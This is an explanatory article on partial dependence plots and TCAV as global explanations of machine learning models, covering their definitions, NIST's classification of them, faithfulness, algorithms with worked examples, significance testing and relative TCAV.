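# Partial Dependence Plots and Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) as Global Explanations of Machine Learning Models

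## What a global explanation is, and why these two methods are called global

Researchers call partial dependence plots (PDPs) and testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) global explanations because each summarises many of a trained machine learning model's predictions instead of accounting for a single one. To draw a PDP, an analyst sets one input, such as income, to the same value in every row of the data, averages the model's predictions, repeats this for a series of values, and plots the averages as a curve. TCAV applies to neural networks, and its inventors tested it on image classifiers. It measures the share of images in a class, such as "zebra", for which moving the network's internal state towards a human concept, such as "striped", raises the network's score for that class.

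### Why trained models need explaining

A trained model is a function that takes a list of features and returns a prediction. Features are input variables, such as a person's age or the brightness of a pixel. The prediction is a number, or a score for each of several classes. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit a set of examples.

In a small model a person can read the parameters directly. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example with data on students in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A linear model predicts the mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese:

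predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade)

Both parameters have a plain meaning. A student with an average grade in Portuguese gets a prediction of 10.46, and each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77. The same example then replaces the linear model with a three-layer neural network that uses all the available features, such as age and parents' education. The mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual grades) on students held back from training falls from 16.0 to 8.9. But the network's parameters no longer mean anything by themselves. A large weight in the first layer might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Looking at single units inside a network does not help much either. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit of an image classifier that responds to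 cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

One answer is to use only models that people can read. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) call these models self-interpretable in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and count decision trees and regressions among them. Researchers disagree about whether such models are less accurate; the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases they are not. The other answer is a post-hoc explanation, which an analyst produces after training and without changing the model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), who introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give a practical reason for this approach, which is that people who already have an accurate working model may not want to replace it.

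PDPs and TCAV are both post-hoc, but they need different access to the model. Anyone who can submit inputs and read predictions can draw a PDP. Computing a TCAV score requires access to the network's internals, so an outside auditor who can only query a model could use PDPs but not TCAV.

### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A neural network computes its prediction in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a final formula turns the logits into probabilities. Kim and colleagues split the network at a chosen layer *l*. The first part, *f_l*, turns an input *x* into the activation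 *f_l(x)*, and the second part, *h_l,k*, turns that activation into the logit for class *k*.

The gradient of the second part lists, for each number in the activation, the rate at which the logit changes when that number rises and the others stay fixed. If a layer had only two numbers and the gradient were (2, −1), raising the first by 0.01 would raise the logit by about 0.02, raising the second by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.01, and doing both would raise it by about 0.01. The gradient therefore gives the effect of a small step in any direction, and TCAV uses it for a step towards a concept. It holds for one input only, since a different photograph has a different activation and usually a different gradient.

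### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why a lender's model refused a particular applicant. A counterfactual is a local explanation that gives a changed input for which the model would have made the opposite decision. For images, a common choice is the saliency map, which colours each pixel by its contribution to the classification. Kim and colleagues object that a saliency map explains the classification of only one picture. Someone who wants to know how a network recognises cats in general has to look through the maps one at a time and infer the general pattern, which a global explanation describes directly.

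Authors differ on how general a global explanation must be. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, requires it to hold for all valid inputs, and *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) likewise says that it aims to explain the model's behaviour over the whole input space. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), Schrouff, Baur and colleagues require only that it explain a class of predictions, and they call TCAV a global method in this sense. In *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a chapter of his online textbook, Christoph Molnar says that global methods describe a model's average behaviour.

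These are different requirements, and the two methods meet the weaker ones. A PDP is global because it averages over every row of the data. A TCAV score is global for one class. If the score for "striped" and "zebra" is 0.8, a step towards "striped" does not raise the zebra logit for a fifth of the zebra photographs. The score also gives no information about how the network recognises horses. Both results also depend on which inputs the analyst uses. In another chapter, *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar draws the curve for a model that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. Over all the penguins together, greater weight makes "female" less likely. When he draws a separate curve for each species from the same model, weight makes little difference for Chinstrap penguins.

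The distinction between local and global explanations is also not sharp. Phillips and colleagues list the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, the counterpart of a PDP for a single row, once as a local explanation and once as a global one. Both classifications are defensible, because one ICE curve describes one row, while a plot of all of them describes the data set. The average of these curves is the PDP. TCAV also summarizes local measurements. Its basic quantity, concept sensitivity, is the rate at which the logit changes when one image's activation moves towards the concept, and the TCAV score is the share of images for which that rate is positive. Both summaries lose information, since opposite effects can cancel in the PDP's average and the TCAV score ignores the size of each sensitivity.

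### NIST's definition and the objection to it

NIST Interagency Report 8312, by Phillips and colleagues (September 2021), names both PDPs and TCAV as examples of global explanations. Two of its four principles for explanations matter most here. An explanation should be meaningful, so that its intended audience understands it, and accurate, so that it correctly reflects how the system generates its output. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, because an explanation can correctly describe how a model reached a wrong answer. They also accept that the two principles can conflict, since people may not understand a detailed explanation and a short one may leave out much of what the system does. The risk of leaving too much out applies to PDPs and TCAV, which reduce a model's behavior to a single curve and a single number, respectively.

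The report defines a global explanation as one that "produces a model that approximates the non-interpretable model", which fits its own examples badly. Under this definition, one could fit a logistic regression to the outputs of an opaque model and read the regression's coefficients. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) still uses this narrow sense and formally defines a global explanation of a model *f* as a second model *T* that has low complexity and approximates *f* well over the region of inputs relevant to the task. One can check such an explanation by giving both models the same new input and comparing their outputs.

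A PDP does not pass this check. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income but very different debts. The opaque model may give them very different predictions, but the PDP for income gives both the same value. Although the curve could be treated as a crude substitute model that ignores every feature except income, the method does not choose the curve to minimise the gap between its predictions and the original model's, and people don't draw PDPs to replace models. A TCAV score is even further from the definition. It is one number for one concept, one class and one layer, so it cannot take a new photograph and produce a prediction to compare with the model's.

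Commenting on NIST's 2020 draft, Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), of the company Truera, called its definition of global explanations "too narrow" and noted that the draft's own examples, including TCAV and PDPs, do not fit it. They proposed that global explanations "provide general visualizations or metrics that characterize model drivers overall or in segments". This describes both methods much better. A PDP is a visualisation, usually over a whole data set, and a TCAV score is a metric for a segment, namely one class. The final report kept the narrow definition where it introduces the two kinds of explanation, but softened it in the subsection on global explanations, where they only "often" involve producing a model.

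The same commenters, in a prose version titled *NISTIR 832 Review*, also asked for global and local methods to be consistent, so that a globally important feature does not turn out to be unimportant for "any decision in particular". This is hard to dispute if it means that the feature must matter to at least some decisions, since a summary should not report an influence that is absent from every decision it covers. Requiring the feature to matter to every decision would be too strong. If a model relies on income for most applicants but hardly at all for those with a recent bankruptcy, a global explanation that reports income as important is still correct about the population.

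NIST's description of TCAV is also inaccurate. TCAV finds a direction for each concept separately, by contrasting examples of the concept with other, usually random, images, and then checks whether a small step in that direction raises a logit. Phillips and colleagues write that the method represents the state of the network "as a linear weighting of human-friendly concepts", which would mean breaking an activation down into a weighted sum of concepts such as "striped" and "red". TCAV scores are not weights and need not add up to any particular total, and several concepts can all score close to 1 for the same class. The phrase may come from Kim and colleagues, who call TCAV a "linear interpretability method", but they mean a linear map between the network's internal numbers and human concepts. The reference that NIST gives for TCAV leads to a 2017 paper by Luisa Zintgraf and others on a different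 technique, prediction difference analysis.

### Faithfulness to the model and knowledge of the world

We can ask whether any PDP or TCAV score is faithful to the model, and whether it gives any information about the world outside the model.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right. NIST calls a similar property explanation accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that faithfulness differs from plausibility, since an explanation can persuade people and still misdescribe the computation behind an output. For example, a high TCAV score for "striped" on zebras is plausible because zebras have stripes, but that alone is not evidence that the score is faithful.

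Faithfulness is harder to check than to define, because nobody can directly observe a model's reasons and compare them with the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and these sometimes rank the same explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks such a test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to them, and how to combine the judgements into one figure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a simple test to language models' explanations of their own answers. It counts an explanation as faithful if people who have seen it can predict the model's answers to similar questions better than people who have not. The same test can be applied to global explanations if the prediction concerns a population. Someone who has seen a PDP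 for income should be better at predicting how the average output shifts when everyone's income rises, and someone who has seen a TCAV score should be better at predicting how often added stripes would raise the zebra logit.

Whether an explanation is informative about the world is a separate question. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish model audit from scientific inference and argue that much research on explanation conflates them. The same plot can be useful for one purpose but not the other. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or legal and ethical norms, so even its behaviour on unrealistic combinations of inputs can be of interest. A scientist wants to use the model to learn about the thing it predicts, and should begin only after several rounds of auditing have given grounds to trust it.

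A similar dispute arose over Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of computing them when features are correlated. One worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery, and the paper concluded that the choice depends on the use. Molnar's chapter on PDPs describes the relationship they show as causal for the model, "but not necessarily for the real world", because the analyst changes a feature and observes how the prediction responds.

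TCAV can separate the two questions in the same way. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, the score was relatively high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. This was credible as a description of the network, which often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, but it would be misleading as a description of the disease.

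A faithful summary of a poor model is therefore useful for finding its faults but of little use for learning about the disease. Inference from an accurate model is more promising but still limited. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a model trained to minimise squared error approximates the expected outcome for given feature values. A suitable summary of such a model can show how the features and outcome are associated in the data, but without further assumptions it cannot show that changing a feature would change the outcome.

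## How a partial dependence plot is computed

Jerome Friedman (2001) introduced partial dependence plots in *Greedy Function Approximation*, a paper mostly about gradient boosting, which builds models out of decision trees. Each tree uses a few yes-or-no questions about the features in a row of data to assign that row a number, and the boosted model adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees. A person can read one small tree but not the sum of hundreds, and Friedman wanted to see how such a model's predictions depended on its most influential features. The predictions of a model with only one or two features can be drawn as a curve or a surface. Partial dependence plots extend this to models with many features by averaging over the features not shown.

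### Friedman's definition

Divide the features into a set S that the analyst wants to study, usually one or two of them, and a set C that holds all the others. The partial dependence function is

PD(x_S) = E over X_C of f(x_S, X_C) = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C

Here f is the trained model, and p(x_C) describes how common each combination of the other features is in the population. In a lender's model with income as the feature of interest, PD(30,000) is the average prediction if every applicant had an income of 30,000 but kept their own age, debts and other features.

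Friedman also considered averaging only over the people whose actual income is 30,000. He objected that such a curve mixes the effect of income with the effects of features correlated with it. If people with low incomes also have more debt, the curve for income would partly reflect the model's use of debt. Averaging over everyone at every income avoids this, but the model then has to extrapolate when features are correlated.

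Nobody knows p(x_C) exactly, so in practice the analyst averages over n rows of data:

estimated PD(x_S) = (1/n) × Σ f(x_S, x_C of row i), summed over rows i = 1 to n

The rows used to compute the plot can come from the model's training data or from data held out of training. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that practitioners disagree about which to use.

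### The algorithm, with a worked example

Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, which describes a package for the statistical language R, gives the procedure for one feature. In slightly expanded form it is:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature.
2. Copy the data, and overwrite the feature with the first grid value in every row.
3. Get the model's prediction for each row of the copy.
4. Average the predictions. The result is the height of the curve at that grid value.
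5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other grid values, and join the points.

Suppose the model is f = 10 + 2·x1 + x1·x2, and the data have four rows, in which x2 is 0, 1, 2 and 5. The last term is an interaction, because raising x1 by one unit adds 2 + x2 to the prediction, which differs from row to row. With a grid of 0, 1 and 2 for x1, the algorithm gives these predictions:

| Row | x1 set to 0 | x1 set to 1 | x1 set to 2 | Slope |
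|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| x2 = 1 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| x2 = 2 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| x2 = 5 | 10 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Average (the PDP) | 10 | 14 | 18 | 4 |

The PDP is the line 10 + 4·x1. *Model Interpretation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the slope for any model of this form as the coefficient of x1 plus the coefficient of the product multiplied by the mean of x2. Here that is 2 + 1 × 2 = 4.

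The curve therefore depends on the data as well as the model. If x2 were 1 instead of 5 in the last row, the mean of x2 would be 1 and the PDP would have a slope of 3, although the model would be the same. The rows' original values of x1 do not affect the averages, since step 2 overwrites them. They matter only if the analyst uses them to choose the grid.

Because the algorithm needs only predictions, Friedman noted that it applies equally to neural networks and support vector machines. It also works for combinations of models. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) drew PDPs for an automatically built model of aircraft noise that combined neural networks, boosted trees and several other kinds of model. This generality probably helps explain why *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) still lists PDPs among the most popular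 global methods.

The algorithm doesn't use the true outcomes, so the analyst has to check the model's accuracy separately.

### ICE curves

Each of the first four rows of the table is an ICE curve, the result of skipping the averaging in step 4. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner et al., 2014) proposed drawing these curves. They require no extra predictions, because the algorithm already makes them all to compute the PDP. If the feature has no interactions in the model, the ICE curves are parallel, so curves with different shapes are evidence of an interaction, which the PDP alone can hide.

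With real data, the curves often start at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Suppose the example model also had a term 50·x2. The four curves would then start at 10, 60, 110 and 260 at x1 = 0. They would rise by only 4, 6, 8 and 14 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2, so they would look almost flat on a plot that shows all four.

Goldstein and colleagues' remedy is the centred ICE curve. The analyst picks a reference value x* and subtracts each curve's own height at that value:

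centred curve for row i = f(x_S, x_C of row i) − f(x*, x_C of row i)

All the curves then pass through zero at x* and show the change in prediction relative to that point. Goldstein and colleagues found the plots easiest to interpret when x* is the smallest or largest observed value of the feature. In the example, centring at x1 = 0 leaves four lines that fan out from zero with slopes of 2, 3, 4 and 7. Centring discards the level of the predictions, so it is best to look at both the centred and uncentred plots.

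They applied this to a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicted house prices in districts of Boston. The PDP for the age of the homes was almost flat, but the centred curves spread out in both directions, with gaps between them reaching about 14% of the full range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested why they spread. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and to fall in districts with smaller ones. Another variant, the derivative ICE plot, shows the slope of each curve instead of its height, so a feature without interactions produces a single line.

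### Units and scales

A PDP keeps the units of both the feature and the prediction, and it can have any shape. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) plots a model's average predicted risk of heart disease against ST depression, the distance in millimetres by which one part of an electrocardiogram trace falls below its baseline. The risk rises gradually up to about 2 mm, then steeply, and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3 mm. A cardiologist can compare these numbers directly with clinical experience. A single coefficient could not represent the steep rise or the plateau.

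For a classifier, the analyst also has to choose whether to plot probabilities or logits, and the choice can change the plot. Suppose a two-class model adds 1 to the logit of every row when some feature rises by one unit. A row that starts with a logit of 0 goes from a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, while a row that starts at −4 goes from about 0.02 to 0.05. The ICE curves are parallel on the logit scale but far from parallel on the probability scale, so the model has an interaction only on the probability scale. The average also depends on the scale. The two starting probabilities average 0.26, but the two starting logits average −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12.

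Greenwell reports that PDPs for classifiers have traditionally used a scale similar to the logit. The value for class k is the logarithm of its predicted probability minus the average of the logarithms for all the classes. Many classifiers, including boosted trees, add up their effects on this kind of scale, so it is better for looking for interactions. Probabilities are easier for most people to understand. Either scale is fine as long as the axis is labeled with the one used.

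### Two features and categories

To study two features together, the analyst overwrites both with each pair of grid values and draws the average predictions as a surface, contour plot or heatmap. In the worked example, the two-feature plot of x1 and x2 reproduces the model because the model has no other features to average over.

Friedman's own example was a boosted model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the concentrations of other chemicals and the geological setting. Gallium and zirconium had the most influence on the predictions. Their joint plot showed that the average prediction hardly changed with one when the other was at its lowest, and that the effect of each grew as the other increased, which two separate curves could not have shown.

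One can also quantify the interaction between two features. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard et al., 2024) gives an example in which the average prediction is 5. Fixing one feature at a certain value changes the average to 10, and fixing only the other changes it to 3. If the two effects added up, fixing both features would give 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. The two-feature partial dependence is 12, so the interaction contributes the remaining 4.

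The analyst sets a categorical feature to each category in turn for every row and draws the average predictions as bars, since the categories may have no natural order. Friedman did this for a model that predicted income from 9,409 questionnaires filled in by shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area. He drew bars for the categorical features and lines for the numerical ones, such as age. Average predicted income peaked between ages 45 and 54. To plot a categorical feature together with a numerical one, he recommended a separate panel for each category.

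### Choosing the grid and marking the data

The grid can use every value in the data, equally spaced values, or quantiles, which divide the rows into groups of equal size. Using every value is often wasteful. In the Boston data, the average number of rooms takes 446 different values across 506 districts, and Greenwell suggests that a much smaller grid would give very reasonable results.

Equal steps work badly for skewed features. If incomes run from 0 to 1,000,000 and the grid has a point every 100,000, nine of the eleven points lie above 100,000, so most of the curve may describe incomes that few people have. Quantiles place more points where there are more rows of data, and Heiß and colleagues note that methodological guidance recommends them. But quantiles leave long gaps in the tails, which the plotting software fills with straight lines.

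Any grid can miss changes in a model's predictions between its points. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *Woodelf++*, imagine a model of television ratings with a sharp peak between 11:30 and 13:00. A grid with points at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 would miss the peak completely. They also imagine a fraud model whose output changes at a salary of exactly 60,000, the default value on a form. Even a grid of 1,000 points might miss that change.

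For models made of decision trees, the curve can be computed exactly. Their predictions can change only where a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds, so a grid of those thresholds captures every jump. On a data set of card payments, Wettenstein and colleagues needed only 66 points to draw the complete curve for the transaction amount, while a grid of 100 equally spaced points put some jumps in slightly the wrong place.

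Readers also need to know where the data lie, because the software will draw a curve even through regions with no data. Friedman put small marks along the horizontal axis at the deciles, the values that divide the rows into ten equal groups. A wide gap between two marks means the rows there are sparse. For two-feature plots, Greenwell's package can limit the surface to the convex hull, the tightest outline without dents that contains all the data points. The hull can still contain large empty areas, for example when the data points form an arc.

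Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each ICE curve at the row's actual value of the plotted feature. The rest of the curve shows predictions for rows the analyst made up. Unlike marks along the axis, the dots can therefore reveal unrealistic combinations of features.

### The cost in predictions

The algorithm needs one prediction for each row at each grid point. With 1,000 rows and 50 grid points, that is 50,000 predictions. A two-feature plot with 50 values for each feature has 2,500 grid points, so it needs 2.5 million predictions.

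This becomes a problem with large data sets. Wettenstein and colleagues timed scikit-learn, a popular Python library, on 472,432 rows of payment data with 397 features. Computing a PDP for every feature took 58.5 minutes with only five grid points each, and they estimated that the plots for all pairs of features would take 35 days. Their algorithm took 14.5 seconds for the single features and 19 seconds for the pairs. The algorithm relies on the structure of decision trees, so it does not work for neural networks. For other models, analysts usually shorten the computation by using a smaller grid, a random sample of the rows, or several processors in parallel.

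Friedman had already described a shortcut for trees. To find the partial dependence at a given income, the shortcut starts at the top of the tree and follows the splits down. At a split on income, it takes the branch that fits the given income. At a split on any other feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. If 70% of the rows went left, the left branch gets a weight of 0.7 and the right branch 0.3. The partial dependence is the weighted average of the numbers at the ends of the branches, and computing it does not require a pass through the data. In the test on the payment data, scikit-learn's version took 3.3 seconds.

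The shortcut is only an approximation. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues point out that when features are correlated, methods of this kind can give different results for two trees that make identical predictions. The curve then depends partly on how the model is built, as well as on what it predicts. According to the scikit-learn user guide page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the library uses the shortcut by default for the tree models that support it. To get the exact average over their own rows, users have to select the slower "brute" method.

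### Reading an importance score off the curve

Greenwell and colleagues proposed ranking features by how far their PDPs are from flat, so that an analyst with 80 features doesn't have to study 80 curves. For a numerical feature, the importance score is the standard deviation of the curve's heights at the grid points. For a categorical feature, it is a quarter of the difference between the highest and lowest bars, which roughly estimates the standard deviation. In the worked example, the heights are 10, 14 and 18, so the score for x1 is 4. The score is in the units of the prediction, so it can be compared across features and across different kinds of model.

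They first tested the score on data simulated from the formula 1 + 3·x1 − 5·x2 plus a little noise, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The scores were 0.90 for x1 and 1.48 for x2 (the paper swaps the two labels). Their ratio of 1.65 is close to the ratio of the coefficients' sizes, 5/3. In a harder test, on a neural network with ten features, the score ranked the five features that affected the outcome above the five that didn't. Two older methods, which calculate importance from the network's weights, each ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The results are encouraging, but in both tests the features were independent of one another, which is rare in real data.

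The score also has the curve's weaknesses. When opposite effects cancel in the PDP, the importance is zero too. R4DS's *Feature Importance*, a set of reading notes on Molnar's textbook, adds that when the grid consists of the feature's distinct values, a value that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. If a single row in the worked example had x1 = 10, adding that value to the grid would make the heights 10, 14, 18 and 50, and raise the score from 4 to about 18. Greenwell and colleagues recognised that outliers could distort the score, and suggested a more robust measure of spread, such as the median absolute deviation. A quantile grid would also help reduce the distortion.

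More recent proposals use curves other than partial dependence plots. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) uses ICE curves, so that opposite effects need not cancel. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses ALE plots, which use only the rows near each feature value.

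## How a TCAV score is computed

A partial dependence plot is useful only if its feature means something to the reader. Income and age do, but an image classifier's features are pixels. A plot of the average zebra probability against the brightness of one pixel would be correct but useless. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV with such models in mind and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They wanted people with little or no expertise in machine learning to be able to use the method (accessibility) and to apply it to any concept, including those that played no part in training (customisation). They also wanted it to work without retraining or changing the model (plug-in readiness) and to describe a whole class of inputs with a single number (global quantification).

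Testing a concept that the user chooses is difficult because a network trained to name animals has no input or output for "striped". Kim and colleagues therefore define a concept by a set of examples and use the network's activations on those examples to represent it.

### From examples to a score

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect concept examples, such as photographs of striped things, and reference examples, usually random photographs.
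2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the concept activations from the reference activations.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept side. This is the CAV.
5. For each image of the class, multiply the gradient of the class logit by the CAV to get the concept sensitivity.
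6. Report the share of these images with a positive concept sensitivity.

The concept examples do not have to come from the model's training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the explanation library Captum, uses 120 pictures each for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", and contrasts them with sets of 120 random photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. More abstract concepts need more examples. In *Detecting Concepts*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, Li mentions "happiness" as a difficult case and advises using more than 50 images per set.

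The examples don't have to be images either. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) uses lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts for a model that classifies film reviews. For a model that predicts income from census data, it uses the rows for women and the rows for men. In *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for Google's tool LIT, the user defines a concept by selecting a slice of the data, which comes close to the aim of accessibility.

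Steps 3 and 4 treat each activation as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the list. Many image classifiers have a separate set of activations for each position in the picture, which the analyst joins into one list. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 numbers at each therefore gives points in 100,352 dimensions. Fitting the linear classifier means looking for weights w and a constant b that make w · a + b positive for the concept activations a and negative for the reference activations. The classifier's boundary is the set of points where this sum is zero. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points in the direction of the shortest path across it. Scaling w to length 1 gives the CAV. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original code fits a linear support vector machine by default, but some analysts use logistic regression or, as in *ConEx* (2026),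 subtract the average reference activation from the average concept activation.

For an image x, the concept sensitivity is

S(x) = limit as ε → 0 of [h_l,k(f_l(x) + ε·v) − h_l,k(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_l,k(f_l(x)) · v

Here v is the CAV, f_l is again the part of the network up to layer l, and h_l,k is the part after it. The expression with the limit is the definition. It moves the activation a tiny distance ε towards the concept and divides the resulting change in the logit by ε. Software computes the expression after the second equals sign, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the products. Li points out that the sign of the result depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. It is positive if the angle is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more.

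The TCAV score is then

TCAV score = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

The images of class k are those labelled "zebra", including any that the network misclassifies.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Their average activations are (3, 1) for the striped photographs and (1, 1) for the random photographs. Subtracting the random average from the striped average gives (2, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives a CAV of (1, 0). Moving towards "striped" therefore means increasing the first neuron's activation and leaving the second's unchanged.

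Suppose also that the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as a1·(a2 − 1). The gradient is (a2 − 1, a1), and its product with the CAV is S = a2 − 1. The sensitivity differs between images because the second neuron determines how much the first one affects the logit, and in which direction. For five zebra photographs, the results might be:

| Photograph | a2 | Concept sensitivity S | Counts towards the score |
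|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. This does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the zebra logit, or that removing them would change 80% of the classifications.

If a2 were 301 in the last photograph, its sensitivity would be 300 instead of 3, but the score would still be 0.8 because it ignores size. Kim and colleagues recognised this and noted that one could use a measure that does not. Captum's documentation, *Concept-based Interpretability*, describes such a measure, which the library reports alongside the usual score. It is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. In the example it is 6.5/7, or 0.93, and changing the last photograph raises it to 0.998. But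 this is still a proportion, and one unusual photograph now almost completely determines it. The average sensitivity, which rises from 1.2 to 60.6, at least keeps the units of the logit. A histogram of the sensitivities would be more informative than any of these numbers.

A low score is also ambiguous because a sensitivity of zero counts the same as a negative one, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*. If a2 were exactly 1 in all five photographs, a small step towards "striped" would not change the logit, and the score would be 0. The score would also be 0 if that step strongly lowered the logit in every photograph.

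### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV and a TCAV score, even if both sets are random. To catch meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random reference examples each time. A meaningful concept should give consistent scores across these runs. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Directions unrelated to the class would be expected to score 0.5 on average.

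A meaningless concept can pass any test by chance, so Kim and colleagues also use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They set this number to 2, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. Li sets it to the number of concepts tested, which is stricter when there are more than two. If someone tested 20 meaningless concepts at each of 10 layers, about five of the 200 tests would pass at a threshold of 0.025. The stricter version therefore seems right, and the correction should arguably count the layers as well.

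Passing the test does not mean that the effect is large. The test statistic is

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

Suppose 500 runs give a mean score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then t is 0.02 / (0.1 / 22.4), or about 4.5. Chance alone would produce a value this far from zero in only about one in 100,000 tests, so the concept passes. Yet a step towards the concept raises the logit for only 52% of the images on average, barely more than half. With the same mean and standard deviation but only 10 runs, t would be about 0.6 and the concept would fail. The analyst chooses the number of runs, and enough runs will make almost any departure from 0.5 statistically significant. A reader therefore needs the mean score and the number of runs as well as the test result.

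Most analysts now use far fewer than 500 runs. Li recommends at least 10, and *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 CAVs per concept with a threshold of 0.05. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, also use 30, but with a stricter threshold of 0.01. They also train CAVs to separate pairs of random sets and compare those CAVs' scores with the concept's scores, rather than assuming that meaningless concepts average 0.5. The random CAVs' mean score is usually very close to 0.5, but measuring it is safer. Repeated runs also help because a single run's score can remain unstable however many reference examples it uses, as Wenkmann and Garreau found.

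In both versions of the test, the concept examples stay the same while the reference examples change. The test can therefore show that a result doesn't depend on which random photographs were chosen, but not that the concept examples represent the concept. If all the striped photographs showed animals, every CAV would point partly towards "animal". The scores for "zebra" could then be consistently high and highly significant because the model responds to animals rather than stripes.

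### Relative TCAV

Related concepts often have similar CAVs, as in Kim and colleagues' example of brown hair and black hair. Pictures of both differ from random photographs in many of the same ways, so an analyst may learn little from their separate scores about which colour matters more. Relative TCAV replaces the random examples with examples of the other concept, so the CAV for brown hair points from black hair towards brown hair. With three textures, the analyst can contrast striped pictures with dotted and meshed pictures combined.

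In the worked example, comparing "striped" with "dotted" instead of with random photographs lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.4. Suppose dotted photographs have an average activation of (1, 3), and a1 is 1 in all five zebra photographs. Against random photographs, the CAV for "dotted" is (0, 1). The sensitivity to "dotted" is a1, which is positive for all five photographs, so "dotted" scores 1.0. The relative CAV from "dotted" to "striped" is (2, −2) scaled to length 1, or about (0.71, −0.71). The sensitivity along this CAV is 0.71 × (a2 − 2), which is positive only for the second and fifth photographs, so the relative score for "striped" is 0.4.

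The scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are both correct, but they measure the effects of different steps. A small step from random photographs towards striped ones raises the logit for four of the five zebras, while a step away from dots and towards stripes raises it for two. A concept can therefore have a low relative score even if it usually raises the logit. It could also have a high relative score if it lowered the logit but the other concept lowered it more. This matters when reading the original paper because many of Kim and colleagues' results, including those for stripes and zebras, are relative scores.

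### Choosing a layer

A TCAV score describes the network's response at one layer, which the analyst chooses. The early layers of an image classifier mostly detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. Kim and colleagues found that the linear classifiers recognised colours with high accuracy throughout the network, but recognised people and objects more accurately in later layers. A score from a later layer also reflects a more direct influence on the logit, because less of the network lies between that layer and the logit.

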